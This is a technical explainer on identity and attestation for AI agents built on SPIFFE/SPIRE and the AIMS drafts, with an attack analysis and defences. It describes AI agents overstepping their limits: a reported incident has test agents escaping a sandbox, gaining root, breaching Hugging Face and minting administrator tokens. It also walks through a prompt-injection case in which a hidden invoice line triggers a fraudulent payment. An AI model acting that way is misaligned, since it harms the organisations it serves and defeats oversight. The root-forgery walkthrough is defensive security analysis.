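The company could write a separate entry for each copy, using a selector such as the pod's own identifier. That suits a few long-running copies. But Lombardo notes that most AI agents run for seconds or minutes, and with SPIRE's default settings a new entry takes up to about ten seconds to reach the node. A copy that runs for 30 seconds could spend a third of that time waiting for its SPIFFE ID. A simpler measure is to log the public key along with the SPIFFE ID. Each node agent generates its own keys, so this at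 least separates callers on different nodes.

AIMS deals with the problem mainly through its audit records. Each record must contain the AI agent's identifier, the user if there is one, the resource, the action, the decision and a number that links related requests. If the AI agent's own software attaches the correct numbers, an investigator can later use them to reconstruct a session that the SPIFFE ID does not distinguish from others. The records do not help the ledger refuse access to one copy of the agent in advance.

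Identification is harder when an AI agent splits a task and starts sub-agents for the parts, as many do. Karthik Rampalli told the Vienna meeting that sub-agents commonly use the credentials of the orchestrator, the agent that started them. Every request then seems to a relying party to come from the orchestrator, and a compromised orchestrator affects the whole chain. Rampalli proposes a remedy called PEDIGREE, which adds a record of delegation at each step.

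Lombardo and Aaron Parecki, who helped write AIMS, questioned the premise. Lombardo asked how a sub-agent could share a credential that requires proof of possession of a key, and Parecki said that OAuth already has ways to prevent such sharing. Their point holds when the sub-agent runs on another machine and cannot reach the key, but it is weaker when the sub-agent runs in the orchestrator's container, because the node agent will give it the same SVID and key as any other program there. If the orchestrator and the sub-agent are parts of one process, they also share its memory.

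The company can separate its sub-agents by running each kind in its own pod, with its own service account and entry. The orchestrator can then pass on a token with fewer permissions than its own. Lombardo also points to a draft by Ashay Raut that adds a field to transaction tokens identifying the AI agent performing the action, so that services along the chain can see the agent as well as the first caller.

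### A coding AI agent on a laptop

A software developer installs an AI agent that edits code and runs commands. The agent runs under the developer's account, reads the same files and uses whatever logins the developer has saved. NIST's August post describes this arrangement as common, convenient and popular with developers. The arrangement lets the agent impersonate the developer and gives it the developer's full access.

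Installing a node agent on the laptop would not fix this by itself. The developer's editor, shell and AI agent all run under the same user ID, so a registration entry that relies on that ID gives all of them the same SPIFFE ID. The AI agent could also still access the saved logins, and a service that accepts those logins does not need an SVID.

A useful name therefore requires some isolation of the AI agent. NIST suggests running the agent in a tightly controlled container, or inside hardened software that limits what it can do. A container also gives the node agent a way to distinguish the AI agent, and it can keep the developer's saved logins out of view. At the June meeting, Rosomakho suggested that companies check the machine itself with the device-management software they already install on employees' computers. None of this helps much with a personal laptop that no company manages.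 NIST concedes in its post that businesses have little or no control over the identity of consumers' AI agents and may struggle to tell an agent from its owner. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, is looking at ways to give an AI agent its own authenticator, bound to the user's identity, but that work is at an early stage.

### AI agents that cross company boundaries

SPIRE can vouch for the payments AI agent because the company runs the node, the node agent and the registration entries. Sheffer, who supports the AIMS work, raised the need for such control as one of three major points in his review. The model suits programs that an organisation builds and runs itself. It is "much less of a fit" for AI agents that a company buys or rents from vendors, because the company may be unable to attest the program, install credentials in it or decide when its identity ends. According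 to Hogan Lovells, NIST's project does not aim to cover external AI agents from untrusted sources, though later phases may.

Crossing the boundary outwards is easier, and products already support it. Lombardo reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the data company Snowflake have all shipped workload identity federation, which lets a customer's program call their services without a stored API key. In such an arrangement, the customer first registers the issuer of its identity tokens with the provider, together with the names that should have access. The program then presents a signed token from that issuer, and the provider checks the signature and returns a short-lived access token. For the payments AI agent, this would replace the API key it uses to call its language model.

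These products show that large providers will accept a workload's identity in place of a key. Lombardo calls them "literally the AIMS model landing in real systems", but federation covers only one connection and would work equally well for a nightly backup script, so it is evidence more for workload identity in general than for a model of AI agents. The products also differ. Justin Richer, one of the working group's chairs, said in Vienna that the implementations were "not homogeneous" and that the group should look into it.

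The Workload Authorization Grant, an IETF draft from August 2026, extends AIMS to AI agents that access a company's systems from an outside platform. For example, an auditing firm might offer an agent that runs on a hosting platform and inspects clients' ledgers. The platform signs a statement that names the agent and lists properties the platform vouches for. Each client decides once whether to trust the platform's signing authority. If it does, its ledger can accept each of the platform's agents on first contact, without registering them separately.

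This means the company doesn't need to control the infrastructure, but it must trust whoever does. SPIRE already relies on this kind of trust when it accepts an identity document from AWS. Here, though, the platform vouches for the AI agent as well as the machine. If its checks are careless, every service that trusts the platform will accept its mistakes.

### Is every AI agent a workload?

Several people at the Vienna meeting disputed the premise of AIMS. One asked that the draft separate "agent" from "workload", and another opposed adopting it at that stage, saying it conflated its definitions. A third said that not all AI agents are workloads, and asked whether something with only a client number and a secret would count as a workload.

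The draft defines an AI agent as a kind of workload, but that doesn't settle whether anyone can check the program as it runs. A customer who sets up an AI agent on a vendor's website may receive only an account number and a secret. The agent runs in a process somewhere, but that process may serve thousands of customers at once, and its SPIFFE ID would name the vendor's service, not this customer's agent. Richer had made much the same point in June. He wanted the work to cover only the cases it suits, and to describe what it looks like "when your agent looks like a workload".

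The draft's defence is that AI agents are software, and that their identity has to be settled before permissions can be sensibly discussed. Rosomakho added in Vienna that people sometimes wrongly treat AI agents as humans. This argument is directed less at the sceptics in the room than at the many groups inventing new identity systems for AI from scratch. Even within WIMSE, *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026), a separate draft by two Huawei engineers, proposed giving AI agents independent identities. Most of those who spoke supported the original draft, some on condition that its definitions be sharpened, and the group adopted it by early September. Its claim is sound for programs that a company runs on its own servers. The claim is also true for the vendor's website but not very useful there, because the workload and what the customer calls an AI agent no longer match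 in scope.

### The right AI agent, following the wrong instructions

Suppose a supplier's invoice contains a line in white text on a white background saying that the supplier has changed banks and that all outstanding invoices should be paid to a new account today. An AI agent that handles payments reads the invoice and sends its text to the language model. The model treats the line as an instruction and returns a request to pay the new account, and the agent's program makes the payment call. This is prompt injection, in which text that an AI agent reads as data takes effect as a command.

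Every check at the ledger succeeds. The certificate is valid, the caller is the payments AI agent, and the access token correctly names Dana, who approved paying invoices. Security engineers call a program like this a confused deputy, because someone without authority has induced it to use its own. Better attestation would not help, because the node is running the right program, unmodified.

AIMS requires keeping credentials away from the language model, so injected text cannot make the model reveal a key, but it can still make the program use one. In a reply to Sheffer, Songbo Bu goes further and proposes treating everything that passes through the model as untrusted and putting the keys behind a separate component, which receives a narrowly defined request and can refuse it. If that component allowed payments only to accounts already on file, it would stop the fraudulent payment. It would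 not stop an injected instruction to pay a genuine supplier twice unless it also had a rule against that.

The other controls have similar gaps. A transaction token fixes the amount only once the authorisation server issues it, so if the injected text changed the amount beforehand, the token protects the wrong amount. Human approval can catch what the rules miss, but Kasselman and colleagues insist that a click in the AI agent's own window is not enough and that the authorisation server must obtain the approval itself, for instance through a notification on Dana's phone. In a newer draft that Lombardo describes, the ledger issues a signed challenge for the specific operation, and the AI agent can only pass that challenge along. But NIST warns in its post that people who receive too many such requests start approving them by reflex, as they do when attackers flood them with login prompts.

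A separate identity still limits the damage. Because the ledger can distinguish the payments AI agent from Dana, the company can give the agent narrower permissions than hers, such as paying only existing suppliers' invoices under £2,000. NIST recommends tight limits of this kind but cautions that an AI agent may look for ways around them, by exploiting a flaw or using a credential that someone left exposed. On the company's node, the agent might find the private keys of every other workload.

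## Why a privileged local attacker can forge software-reported evidence

Suppose a hostile web page gets the research AI agent to run a command that exploits a kernel flaw. The attacker now has root on the node, where the payments AI agent is also running. The attacker can then connect to the node agent, pose as the payments AI agent and receive a valid SVID for `spiffe://example.org/ai/payments`, even though nobody has tampered with the payments AI agent and its registration entry is correct.

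The argument that this must work has four premises:

1. The node agent knows a caller only through the kernel and other software on the node.
2. Root can change what that software reports.
3. Nothing outside root's control signs the report.
4. The node agent decides from the report alone whether to release the credential.

If all four are true, root can obtain the SVID of any workload the node agent serves. Some have apparent exceptions, and most proposed software fixes are attempts to make one of them false.

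### Where the node agent gets its information

SPIFFE's endpoint specification suggests that the node agent identify a caller by inspecting the kernel's records or by asking the orchestrator, the system that started the workload. *Scrutinizing SPIRE to Sensibly Strengthen SPIFFE Security (Part One)* (Cappos, Gilman and colleagues, 2020), a review of an early version of SPIRE, calls the resulting facts "locally-trusted" attributes. The node agent accepts nothing that a workload claims about itself, and Feldman and colleagues describe any selector that a workload can manipulate as "inherently insecure". Refusing such claims protects the node agent from a dishonest workload, but it leaves the kernel and local services as its only sources of evidence.

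SPIRL's *Linux Workload Attestor* describes a program that also identifies workloads from the kernel's process information. SPIFFE's Broker API requires a server to independently verify any workload that a broker refers to. The specification's examples of secure sources for this check are the kernel's process records and the container runtime, the program that creates containers. Both are independent of the broker, but an attacker with root access can tamper with them.

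SPIFFE's endpoint specification also allows the orchestrator to place a separate socket in each container. The node agent can then identify a caller by the socket it uses, without looking up a process. This guards against ordinary programs, which can reach only the socket in their own container, but not against root, which can open every socket on the node.

If the node agent consulted the Kubernetes control plane, an attacker with root on the node could not invent a pod that Kubernetes never scheduled, but could still pass off a process as part of a real pod. The control plane usually runs on other machines and has its own list of the pods it assigned to the node, with their namespaces, service accounts and images. Root on the node cannot rewrite that list, but the control plane has no information about process numbers. Only software on the node can link process 4120 to the payments pod,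 and the attacker can forge that link.

### What root can change

Linux keeps track of containers through control groups, which are designed to count and limit the memory and processor time that a set of processes uses. When a container starts, the container runtime puts its processes into a group whose name includes identifiers for the container and the pod. SPIRE's Kubernetes plugin uses this name as evidence of identity, but the kernel enforces the group's limits without interpreting its name or checking which processes belong in it.

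Moving a process from one group to another is ordinary administration. The container runtime, which runs as root, does it for every container it starts. An attacker with root has the same permission, so there is no kernel flaw to patch. The weakness is that credentials are issued based on a record root can edit, which lets root obtain credentials it should not have.

The node agent's other sources are no safer:

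- Root can start a program under any user number, so a selector such as `unix:uid:1000` is no obstacle.
- The kernel records which program file each process is running, but this record can change too. In March 2020, a developer asked on the Linux kernel mailing list for a more reliable way to identify the process at the other end of a socket. Eric Biederman, a kernel developer, replied that even with a reliable process reference, a process's executable record could be changed to point to another file.
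- The kubelet supplies the pod's details. Vega noted in 2020 that the node agent, as then configured, did not verify the kubelet's identity, and recommended switching that check on. The check stops an ordinary program from posing as the kubelet. Root can copy the real kubelet's key or alter the kubelet itself.

An attacker with root access can also modify the node agent so that it ignores the selectors and returns whichever SVID the attacker wants. Some Linux systems enforce policies that deny certain operations even to root, and a well-written policy might block a particular forgery. But the kernel enforces these policies, so an attacker who controls the kernel can bypass them.

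### Unit 42's experiment

In 2026 Unit 42 published an experiment in which its researchers forged the link between a process and its container on a working Kubernetes cluster. The cluster's node agent ran the Kubernetes and Unix plugins. The researchers wrote a registration entry for a pod called `workload-a`, with one selector for its namespace and one for its service account, the same two kinds that the company's payments entry uses. They confirmed that the pod could obtain its identity.

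They then asked the node agent for a JWT-SVID from a shell on the node, outside any pod. The agent refused with a "PermissionDenied" error because the shell did not belong to `workload-a`'s container and so lacked the selectors the entry required.

Next, the researchers used root to change the kernel's record so that the shell appeared to belong to `workload-a`'s container. This did not disturb the real pod. When they repeated the request, the node agent returned a valid JWT-SVID with `workload-a`'s SPIFFE ID as its subject. The token was issued for the audience the researchers had chosen and lasted the default five minutes.

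The refusal shows that SPIRE does not simply give identities to anyone working on the node, and that the selectors worked while the record was accurate. Between the two requests, the researchers changed only the record of which container the shell belonged to. The shell, client program, socket and registration entry stayed the same.

Every step that relied on that record worked correctly. The plugin read the container and pod identifiers, the kubelet returned accurate details for the pod with those identifiers, and the details matched the entry. The token's signature was genuine, so a relying party could not have told this token from one the pod had requested.

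The researchers tested only one cluster, so their results do not establish how often attackers are in a position to do this. But the configuration was ordinary, with SPIRE's own Kubernetes plugin and a typical entry. Unit 42 states that it "has not observed this technique exploited in the wild", but this is only limited reassurance because a forged request follows the normal procedure and would be hard to spot afterwards.

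### Signatures that cover something else

The several signatures used in attestation can make the evidence look stronger than it is. AWS's signed identity document remains accurate after an attacker gains root, because the machine is still the same. The SPIRE server signs the SVID without directly inspecting the calling process. Between these two signatures, the node agent receives unsigned facts about that process from the kernel and the kubelet.

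Developers can also sign container images. Teleport's *Sigstore Workload Attestation* describes a system that checks these signatures before it issues an SVID. A program on the node determines which image the caller is running and fetches that image's signatures from the company's image registry. The central service then evaluates them against the company's policy. An attacker cannot forge the image signature, and an unapproved image will fail the check. But the check depends on the program on the node identifying the caller's image correctly. If root makes a malicious process appear to belong to the payments container, the system will fetch the payments image's genuine signatures and approve the request.

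Having the node agent sign its report would not prevent forgery, because root can read the signing key from the node agent's memory. This is true even if the key is encrypted on disk, since the node agent has to decrypt it before use. To prevent forgery, the signature would have to come from a component that root cannot alter and that observes the caller directly. A TPM can keep a key away from root, but that does not mean it has any information about individual processes.

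### From the report to the credential

An entry matches a caller when all the entry's selectors, *E*, are among those collected for the caller, *W* (*E* ⊆ *W*). If root can make the node agent collect for the attacker's process (*W*ₐ) at least the selectors it collects for the payments AI agent (*W*ₚ), then *W*ₚ ⊆ *W*ₐ. Any entry that matches the payments AI agent has *E* ⊆ *W*ₚ, so *E* ⊆ *W*ₐ and the entry also matches the attacker's process, however many selectors it contains.

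No later step in the procedure can detect the forgery. The node agent normally has its X.509-SVIDs ready, so it can answer a forged request without contacting the server. The server signs a JWT-SVID when the node agent needs a new one, but it can verify only that an authorised node agent made the request.

Since each node agent has only its own node's entries, though, a forged request cannot produce an identity that belongs solely on other machines.

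### Unprivileged processes and root inside a container

An unprivileged program cannot carry out these attacks. The research AI agent can connect to the node agent's socket, but it will receive only its own SVID. The kernel prevents it from moving itself into the payments container's control group or altering the kubelet. The node agent can therefore rely on the kernel's evidence about such a program.

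An unprivileged attacker can still try to exploit timing, because the kernel reuses process numbers. The attacker's program could connect to the socket and exit. If the payments AI agent then started under the same number before the node agent looked it up, the node agent would collect facts about the wrong process. SPIRE includes a component that detects when a caller exits, and SPIFFE's documentation for it advises developers to confirm, after collecting the facts, that the original caller is still running. This defence works because an unprivileged attacker cannot interfere with what the kernel reports.

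Root inside a container usually cannot forge the evidence either, because the kernel confines it too. In the container record that Unit 42 published, the control group interface is read-only, so a program in that container could read its own entry but not change it through that interface. A debugging pod running as root therefore cannot repeat the experiment if its container is properly confined.

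The confinement fails if the attacker escapes from the container. In *Scrutinizing SPIRE to Sensibly Strengthen SPIFFE Security (Part Two)*, Cappos and colleagues rated a container escape as more likely than a memory flaw in the code that reads certificates. They had each participant score the likelihood of a capability and the impact of an attack, then multiplied the two medians. These scores are the judgement of people who knew the code well and are not based on attack statistics. Feldman and colleagues wrote that because SPIRE treats workloads as untrusted, an operator is always "only one or two attacks away from node compromise".

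An attacker who wants to run code inside a conventional web service first has to find a flaw in it. The research AI agent runs commands as part of its job, so an attacker who can influence what it reads may be able to skip that step and need only a way to escape to the host.

### Stricter selectors and image hashes

Unit 42 recommends relying less on weak selectors. This helps when the wrong pod requests an identity or a registration entry is careless, but it does not stop an attacker with root. Unit 42's printout for one test pod contains 16 Kubernetes selectors, including the pod's name, labels, owner and image hash. The plugin looks up all of them from the same container and pod identifiers, so an attacker who forges those identifiers obtains all 16 selectors. An entry that requires all of them is therefore no harder to satisfy than one that requires two.

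An attacker can pass even the image hash check, although nobody can feasibly build a different image with the same hash. The node agent receives the hash that Kubernetes has on file for the container to which the caller appears to belong, and never hashes the calling process itself. If the attacker's process appears to belong to a container that started from the approved image, the agent receives the approved hash.

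### Hashes of the running program

A hash of the caller's program file is better evidence, because the node agent computes it from the process and not from the pod's details. SPIRE's Unix plugin can compute this hash. According to its documentation, *Agent plugin*, the feature is off by default and requires the node agent to run as root or as the same user as the workload. Operators may want to limit the size of the files it hashes so that a malicious workload can't keep the node agent busy with very large ones.

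If Unit 42's entry had required the hash of `workload-a`'s program, changing the container record alone would probably not have been enough, because the caller was a SPIRE client program started from a shell and its hash would have differed. An attacker with root access could still pass the hash check. Root can start the genuine program and take control of it through a debugger, which leaves the file on disk and its hash unchanged. Root can also exploit the weakness that Biederman described and change which file the kernel associates with the process, or alter the node agent so that it reports the expected hash.

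The hash is also less informative for many AI agents. If an AI agent is written in Python, the kernel records the Python interpreter as the program file, and the AI agent's code is data that the interpreter reads. The research AI agent, the payments AI agent and an attacker's script could all have the same hash. Packaging each AI agent as a self-contained executable would help, but the hash would still not cover instructions or code that the program loads later.

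### Moving the check into the kernel

Some vendors propose moving workload identity into the kernel. In an October 2025 post, the company Riptides criticised SPIRE for leaving certificates, renewal and enforcement too close to ordinary programs, according to a summary by NHI Mgmt Group, which publishes research on machine identity. In Riptides' design, the kernel holds the private keys and uses them when a workload opens a connection, so the workload never handles its own key.

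This keeps the key from leaking through a careless log entry or a flaw that lets an attacker read the payments AI agent's memory. Code in the kernel can also observe a process from the moment it starts, instead of looking it up later by process ID. If the kernel kept its own protected record of each process's origin, root could no longer forge that origin by editing a control group. An attacker would have to load code into the kernel or exploit a flaw in it. On a system that accepts only signed kernel code, that is considerably harder than the change Unit 42 made.

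On many machines, though, root can load kernel code, which lets the attacker control both the record and the program that reads it. Even where root cannot do this, the attacker in the opening example has already exploited a kernel flaw. The relying party would receive an ordinary certificate and could not tell whether the kernel that used the key was intact. Moving the check into the kernel therefore makes the second premise false only for an attacker with root who does not control the kernel.

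### If root can steal the keys anyway

Root could copy the key for `/ai/payments` from the node agent's memory without forging anything, so one could question whether the forgery matters.

For X.509-SVIDs, forgery gives root no identity that it could not have stolen from the node agent. The main difference is that forgery takes less effort. To copy keys from memory, an attacker has to find them among the program's other data, and the layout can change with each release. A forged request uses the documented interface, and the reply arrives in a standard format together with the trust bundle. Unit 42 automated the forgery method in a tool for defenders.

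The two attacks differ more for JWT-SVIDs. The tokens in memory may name the wrong audience for the service the attacker wants to reach. With a forged request, the attacker picks the audience and receives a new token for it. An attacker could also do this by taking over the node agent's credential and posing as the agent to the server, but that requires more knowledge of SPIRE's internals.

Forgery matters most when a company has already protected its keys. Suppose it moves the key for `/ai/payments` into a separate component that signs on request and never releases the key. An attacker with root can no longer copy the key from memory. But if the component relies on the node's software to identify callers, the attacker can forge a caller's identity and have the component sign anything. Preventing forgery alone would not be enough either, because the attacker could still copy unprotected keys.

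A forged request can also mislead an investigation. If someone uses a stolen key, the node agent's records may not match the connections the ledger received. After a forged request, however, the records can show a normal request from the payments container, and an investigator who trusts them may blame the payments AI agent.

### Timing a checksum

Academic researchers use "software-based attestation" to mean something quite different from what SPIRE does. The academic methods try to detect a compromised machine without special hardware by measuring how long it takes to answer a challenge. If they worked on servers, they would be a serious exception to the claim that nothing outside root's control confirms the evidence, because the verifier measures the time with its own clock.

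SWATT, published in 2004 for small embedded devices, works as follows:

1. The verifier sends the device a random number.
2. The device uses the number to generate a long, unpredictable sequence of memory addresses, and computes a checksum of what it reads there.
3. The device returns the checksum.
4. The verifier, which knows what the memory should contain, checks both the answer and the time it took.

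Malware that has altered memory can keep a copy of the original contents and read from the copy whenever the sequence reaches an altered address. But it has to check each address first, and the extra instructions slow it down.

In 2005, *Pioneer*, by Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, extended the idea to a full-sized computer with an Intel Pentium IV Xeon processor. Pioneer's checksum covers its own code and a small function that the verifier wants to run, so a correct and timely answer is evidence that the function will run unmodified. The researchers used it to build a detector for rootkits, malicious software that hides inside the kernel.

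The size of the delay determines whether this is practical. Suppose the checksum makes *n* memory reads, each taking *c* cycles, on a processor that runs at *f* cycles per second. An uncompromised machine takes *nc*/*f* seconds. If malware adds *d* cycles to each read, the compromised machine takes *n*(*c* + *d*)/*f* seconds. With 300 million reads, 20 cycles per read, one extra cycle and a 3 GHz processor, the uncompromised machine takes 2.0 seconds and the compromised one takes 2.1.

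A network can easily add a tenth of a second. *PowerAlert* (2017), a paper on a different way of checking a machine's integrity, points out that Pioneer measures the round trip across the network, so heavy congestion would cause many false alarms. The verifier could make the test ten times longer, which would raise the two times to 20 and 21 seconds, a difference larger than most network delays. But modern processors change speed with temperature and load. An honest machine running at 2.8 GHz would take 21.4 seconds and look infected, while an infected one running at 3.2 GHz would take 19.7 seconds and look clean. A longer test cannot fix this, because it increases the error from processor speed in the same proportion as the delay from infection. It would also occupy a production server for 20 seconds at a time.

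Other assumptions fail on servers. The verifier has to know the exact hardware, but a cloud customer rents a share of a machine whose processor also serves other customers. The checksum code has to be the fastest possible, since otherwise an attacker could write a faster version and use the time saved to hide the malware. Above all, the machine must have no outside help during the test. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, notes that software-based schemes rest on stronger assumptions than other kinds of attestation and use no keys. Without a key, the verifier cannot tell which machine computed the answer. A compromised server could pass the question to a faster computer that has a clean copy of the memory and return its reply in time. Someone testing a sensor on a workbench can rule this out by seeing that it is connected to nothing else, but a server has to stay on the network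 to do its job.

Software-only attestation has proved difficult even on small devices. Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009) built working attacks on commodity wireless sensors. One compressed the legitimate program to make room for malicious code. Another used a return-oriented rootkit, which strings together fragments of the device's existing code. They also broke SWATT and a related family of schemes with specific attacks, and argued that the problems would be hard to fix. Other researchers disputed some of the findings. Work on timing-based attestation continues, and *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) again aims at a software-only root of trust.

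Even a perfect timing test would not have caught Unit 42's forgery. Pioneer's rootkit detector looks for a modified kernel, but Unit 42 did not need to modify the kernel's code because it could change a record that the kernel allows root to change.

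## What a compromised machine exposes, and what software controls can limit

An attacker with root on a node can obtain any credential that the node agent can supply. The practical questions are how an attacker could gain root on a machine that runs AI agents, how many identities that would expose, and how far ordinary software controls can reduce the likelihood of compromise or the number of identities exposed.

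### Routes to root

The research AI agent runs commands as part of its job, and strangers wrote much of the text it bases those commands on. It may install a package that a web page recommends or build a program from someone else's repository. If an attacker gets code running in the agent's container that way, a single flaw in the shared kernel or in the software that starts containers may be enough to gain root on the host.

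Such flaws have been frequent. In November 2025 the maintainers of runc, a program that Docker and Kubernetes commonly use to start containers, disclosed CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565 and CVE-2025-52881. All three allow a full breakout from the container, according to the advisory on Openwall's security mailing list (2025). To exploit them, an attacker must be able to start containers with custom mounts, the settings that determine which files a container can reach. CNCF (2025), the foundation that hosts SPIFFE, points out that a Dockerfile, the recipe for building a container image, can contain such settings. An AI coding agent that builds images from other people's repositories could therefore run a malicious Dockerfile during its normal work.

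CVE-2026-31431, known as Copy Fail, lets an unprivileged user become root on various Linux distributions. The flaw was nine years old when it became public. The Hacker News (2026) reported in May that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* also has entries for Dirty Frag, Dirty Decrypt and PinTheft, all dated within two days of its entry for Copy Fail.

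CVE-2026-53362 matters most here because it leads directly from a container to the host. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* (2026) explains that a user inside a container could become root on the host and bypass SELinux, a kernel policy system that can restrict even root. The flaw affected Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10, and Red Hat has released fixes. *CVE-2026-53362 Exploited for Linux Container Escape* (Smith, 2026) reports that on 27 August CISA listed the flaw as exploited.

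AI agents have already gained root on machines without a human attacker directing them. In August 2026 OpenAI published a technical report on models it had been testing for their ability to exploit software. On 19 July, agents in one of its sandboxes noticed that the machine's kernel had CVE-2026-53362. They adapted a public exploit, left their container and obtained root on the node. Eight days earlier, other agents from the tests had separately broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they ran code on 41 of its production servers and gained root on at least one. They got root by taking over a workload that already had privileged access to the host.

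OpenAI had asked these models to write exploits and was running them with reduced safeguards, so the incident doesn't show how often an AI agent that researches suppliers would do the same. But an attacker can plant instructions in a web page that tell such an agent to try. The incident leaves little doubt that a current model can get from a container to root if the node has a known, unpatched flaw.

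### What root on one node yields

Suppose the attacker now has root on the node that runs the company's two AI agents. The attacker can obtain:

- Every identity for which the node is authorised, whether or not the workload has started there. If the payments entry covers ten nodes and the payments AI agent is running on one, root on any of the ten can get its identity.
- The private keys already in the node agent's cache, which remain useful until their certificates expire.
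- New credentials for as long as the server trusts the node agent. Node agents may renew their own certificates, as Vega notes, so an attacker who copies the node agent's SVID and its key can keep renewing too. The access doesn't lapse until the operator evicts the node agent, which means withdrawing the server's trust in it.
- Credentials that have nothing to do with SPIFFE. Smith advises administrators to treat all registry, cloud and Kubernetes tokens available to the node as exposed.

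Defenders can measure this reach on their own nodes with Unit 42's tool, Spooffe. Its forgery function looks for running workloads and requests an identity for each, so it can miss identities that the node agent has cached for workloads running elsewhere. The node's list of registration entries is a more reliable guide.

The SPIRE server's signing key never leaves the server, so the attacker cannot issue identities under made-up names. The attacker also cannot obtain identities that belong only on other nodes. The ledger's limits on what the payments AI agent may pay still apply to an impostor.

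These limits hold only if none of the exposed credentials gives access to something more powerful. The AI agents at Hugging Face tried several credentials they had taken from its servers. With one set, which identified a single node, an AI agent could read that node's details and its pod, but Kubernetes refused its requests for wider listings and secrets. Another AI agent used a worker program's token to get a secret for Hugging Face's cluster management tool, and with that secret it could list about 54 Kubernetes destinations.

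The company in the example has a similar weak point, because SPIRE assigns machines to `ai-nodes` based on their `pool` tag in AWS. If a machine's cloud permissions let it edit its own tags, an attacker with root on that machine may be able to move it into another pool and collect that pool's identities as well. The company should deny its machines that permission.

### If the attacker reaches the SPIRE server

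A compromised SPIRE server exposes every identity in the trust domain. The attacker can make the server sign any name under `example.org` for a key the attacker holds, without involving a node agent or selectors. Access to the server's database is nearly as bad. Vega warns that an attacker with this access could register workloads or add keys to the trust bundle, so that other programs would accept credentials the attacker signed.

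In this case the company has to rebuild the server, remove the old signing keys from the trust bundle and reissue every certificate, because evicting nodes doesn't fix the problem. Something similar happened during OpenAI's incident in Artifactory, a store for software packages. AI agents in a later test found signing material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make themselves a new administrator token. They could make another at any time, so they didn't need to keep a foothold on the server.

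The project's own threat study, *Scrutinizing SPIRE to Sensibly Strengthen SPIFFE Security* (Cappos, Gilman and colleagues, 2018), put the server at the top of its list. It examined version 0.6.1 of SPIRE and considered four kinds of attack: stealing an identity, getting the system to issue a misleading one, taking control of a component, and overloading it. For each kind, a grid of possible victims and attacker starting points showed what the attacker would need, such as an escape from a container. An entry of "None" meant that the design itself already gave the attacker enough. The study then ranked the attacks by their combined scores for impact and likelihood.

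Nine of the ten highest scores went to attacks that required nothing beyond the design. In the top four, a malicious server stole or misrepresented identities. Cappos and colleagues saw little benefit in hiding the signing key better, because an attacker who controls the server can have it sign anything without seeing the key. Splitting the signing among several parties would help, but they judged it too complex for the benefit. The only other attack in the top ten was overloading the server with requests, and they recommended rate limits to counter it.

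Cappos and colleagues assumed a single server in their 2018 study. In 2020 Vega described deployments with several servers, each with its own root key, and nested deployments in which a few top servers sign for the ones below. Having more servers helps SPIRE survive the loss of one, but it also gives attackers more targets, because each server can still sign names for the whole trust domain. Splitting the company into smaller trust domains contains the damage from a compromised server.

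The study also treated container escapes as a hypothetical class of flaw and did not cover how a node joins. It rated memory flaws in the code that reads certificates as unlikely, and this is the estimate most likely to be out of date. The AI agents in OpenAI's tests found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and built working attacks on them, so flaws that once seemed too laborious to find may now be practical to find.

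### Placement and the number of exposed identities

An operator can reduce what a compromised node exposes by authorising each identity on fewer nodes. Suppose a company has *M* nodes, all equally likely to be compromised, and its registration entries allow identity *i* on *rᵢ* of them. If an attacker gains root on one node at random, the chance that this node can supply identity *i* is *rᵢ*/*M*. Adding up these chances gives the average number of identities that one compromised node exposes:

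*X* = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *rₙ*)/*M*

With 20 nodes and 40 identities, *X* is 40 × 20/20 = 40 if every node can supply every identity. If each identity is allowed on only two nodes, *X* falls to 40 × 2/20 = 4.

Few companies can restrict everything this tightly, so the payments AI agent is a sensible place to start. The table compares letting it run on all 20 nodes with giving it two nodes that run nothing else.

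| Chance that the attacker can obtain the payments identity | Allowed on all 20 nodes | Two dedicated nodes |
|---|---|---|
| One node compromised, all equally likely | 100% | 10% |
| Three nodes compromised, all equally likely | 100% | 28% |
| One node compromised, each shared node ten times as likely as a dedicated one | 100% | 1.1% |

The 28% figure is one minus the chance that all three compromised nodes are among the other 18, which is (18 × 17 × 16)/(20 × 19 × 18), or about 72%. The last row is more realistic because only the shared nodes run AI agents that read the open web and execute commands. If each of the 18 shared nodes has ten times the risk of a dedicated one, the two dedicated nodes account for 2/182 of the total risk, or about 1%.

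This improvement lowers the average *X* only slightly. If the other 39 identities are all allowed on the remaining 18 nodes, *X* falls from 40 to (39 × 18 + 2)/20 = 35.2. The formula gives a program that publishes the canteen menu the same weight as one that moves money. To account for the difference, the company can multiply each *rᵢ*/*M* by an estimate of the loss an impostor with that identity could cause.

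Telling Kubernetes to run the payments AI agent on particular nodes is only half of the change. In the company's current registration entries, both AI agents have the parent `ai-nodes`, so every machine in that group holds the payments key wherever Kubernetes has placed the pod. The administrator also has to create a separate group and move the payments entry into it:

```
spire-server entry create -node \
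    -spiffeID spiffe://example.org/payments-nodes \
    -selector aws_iid:tag:pool:payments

spire-server entry create \
    -parentID spiffe://example.org/payments-nodes \
    -spiffeID spiffe://example.org/ai/payments \
    -selector k8s:ns:payments \
    -selector k8s:sa:invoice-payer
```

Operators must then delete the old payments entry, or the shared nodes will continue to receive it. They must also add a Kubernetes rule that keeps other pods off the dedicated nodes.

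Dedicated nodes stop an attacker with root on the research AI agent's machine from obtaining the payments identity there. They do not stop someone with administrative control of Kubernetes, who can start a privileged pod on any node, as AI agents did in OpenAI's own cluster during the July incident. They do not help if the payments AI agent follows instructions in a malicious invoice, because it already has the identity. They also add expense, because two nodes may sit idle for most of the week, and reduce resilience, because payments cannot go out if both fail on payment day.

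### Making root harder to obtain

A privileged container has few of the restrictions that normally separate a container from its host, so an attacker who can start or enter one usually doesn't need a kernel flaw to reach the host. Unit 42 recommends prohibiting such containers, along with direct access to the host. Hugging Face's experience supports this advice, because the AI agents there became root through a workload that already had these privileges. A complete ban is rarely possible, because the node agent has to see the host's processes and monitoring tools often need similar access. The operator therefore has a short list of exceptions to guard.

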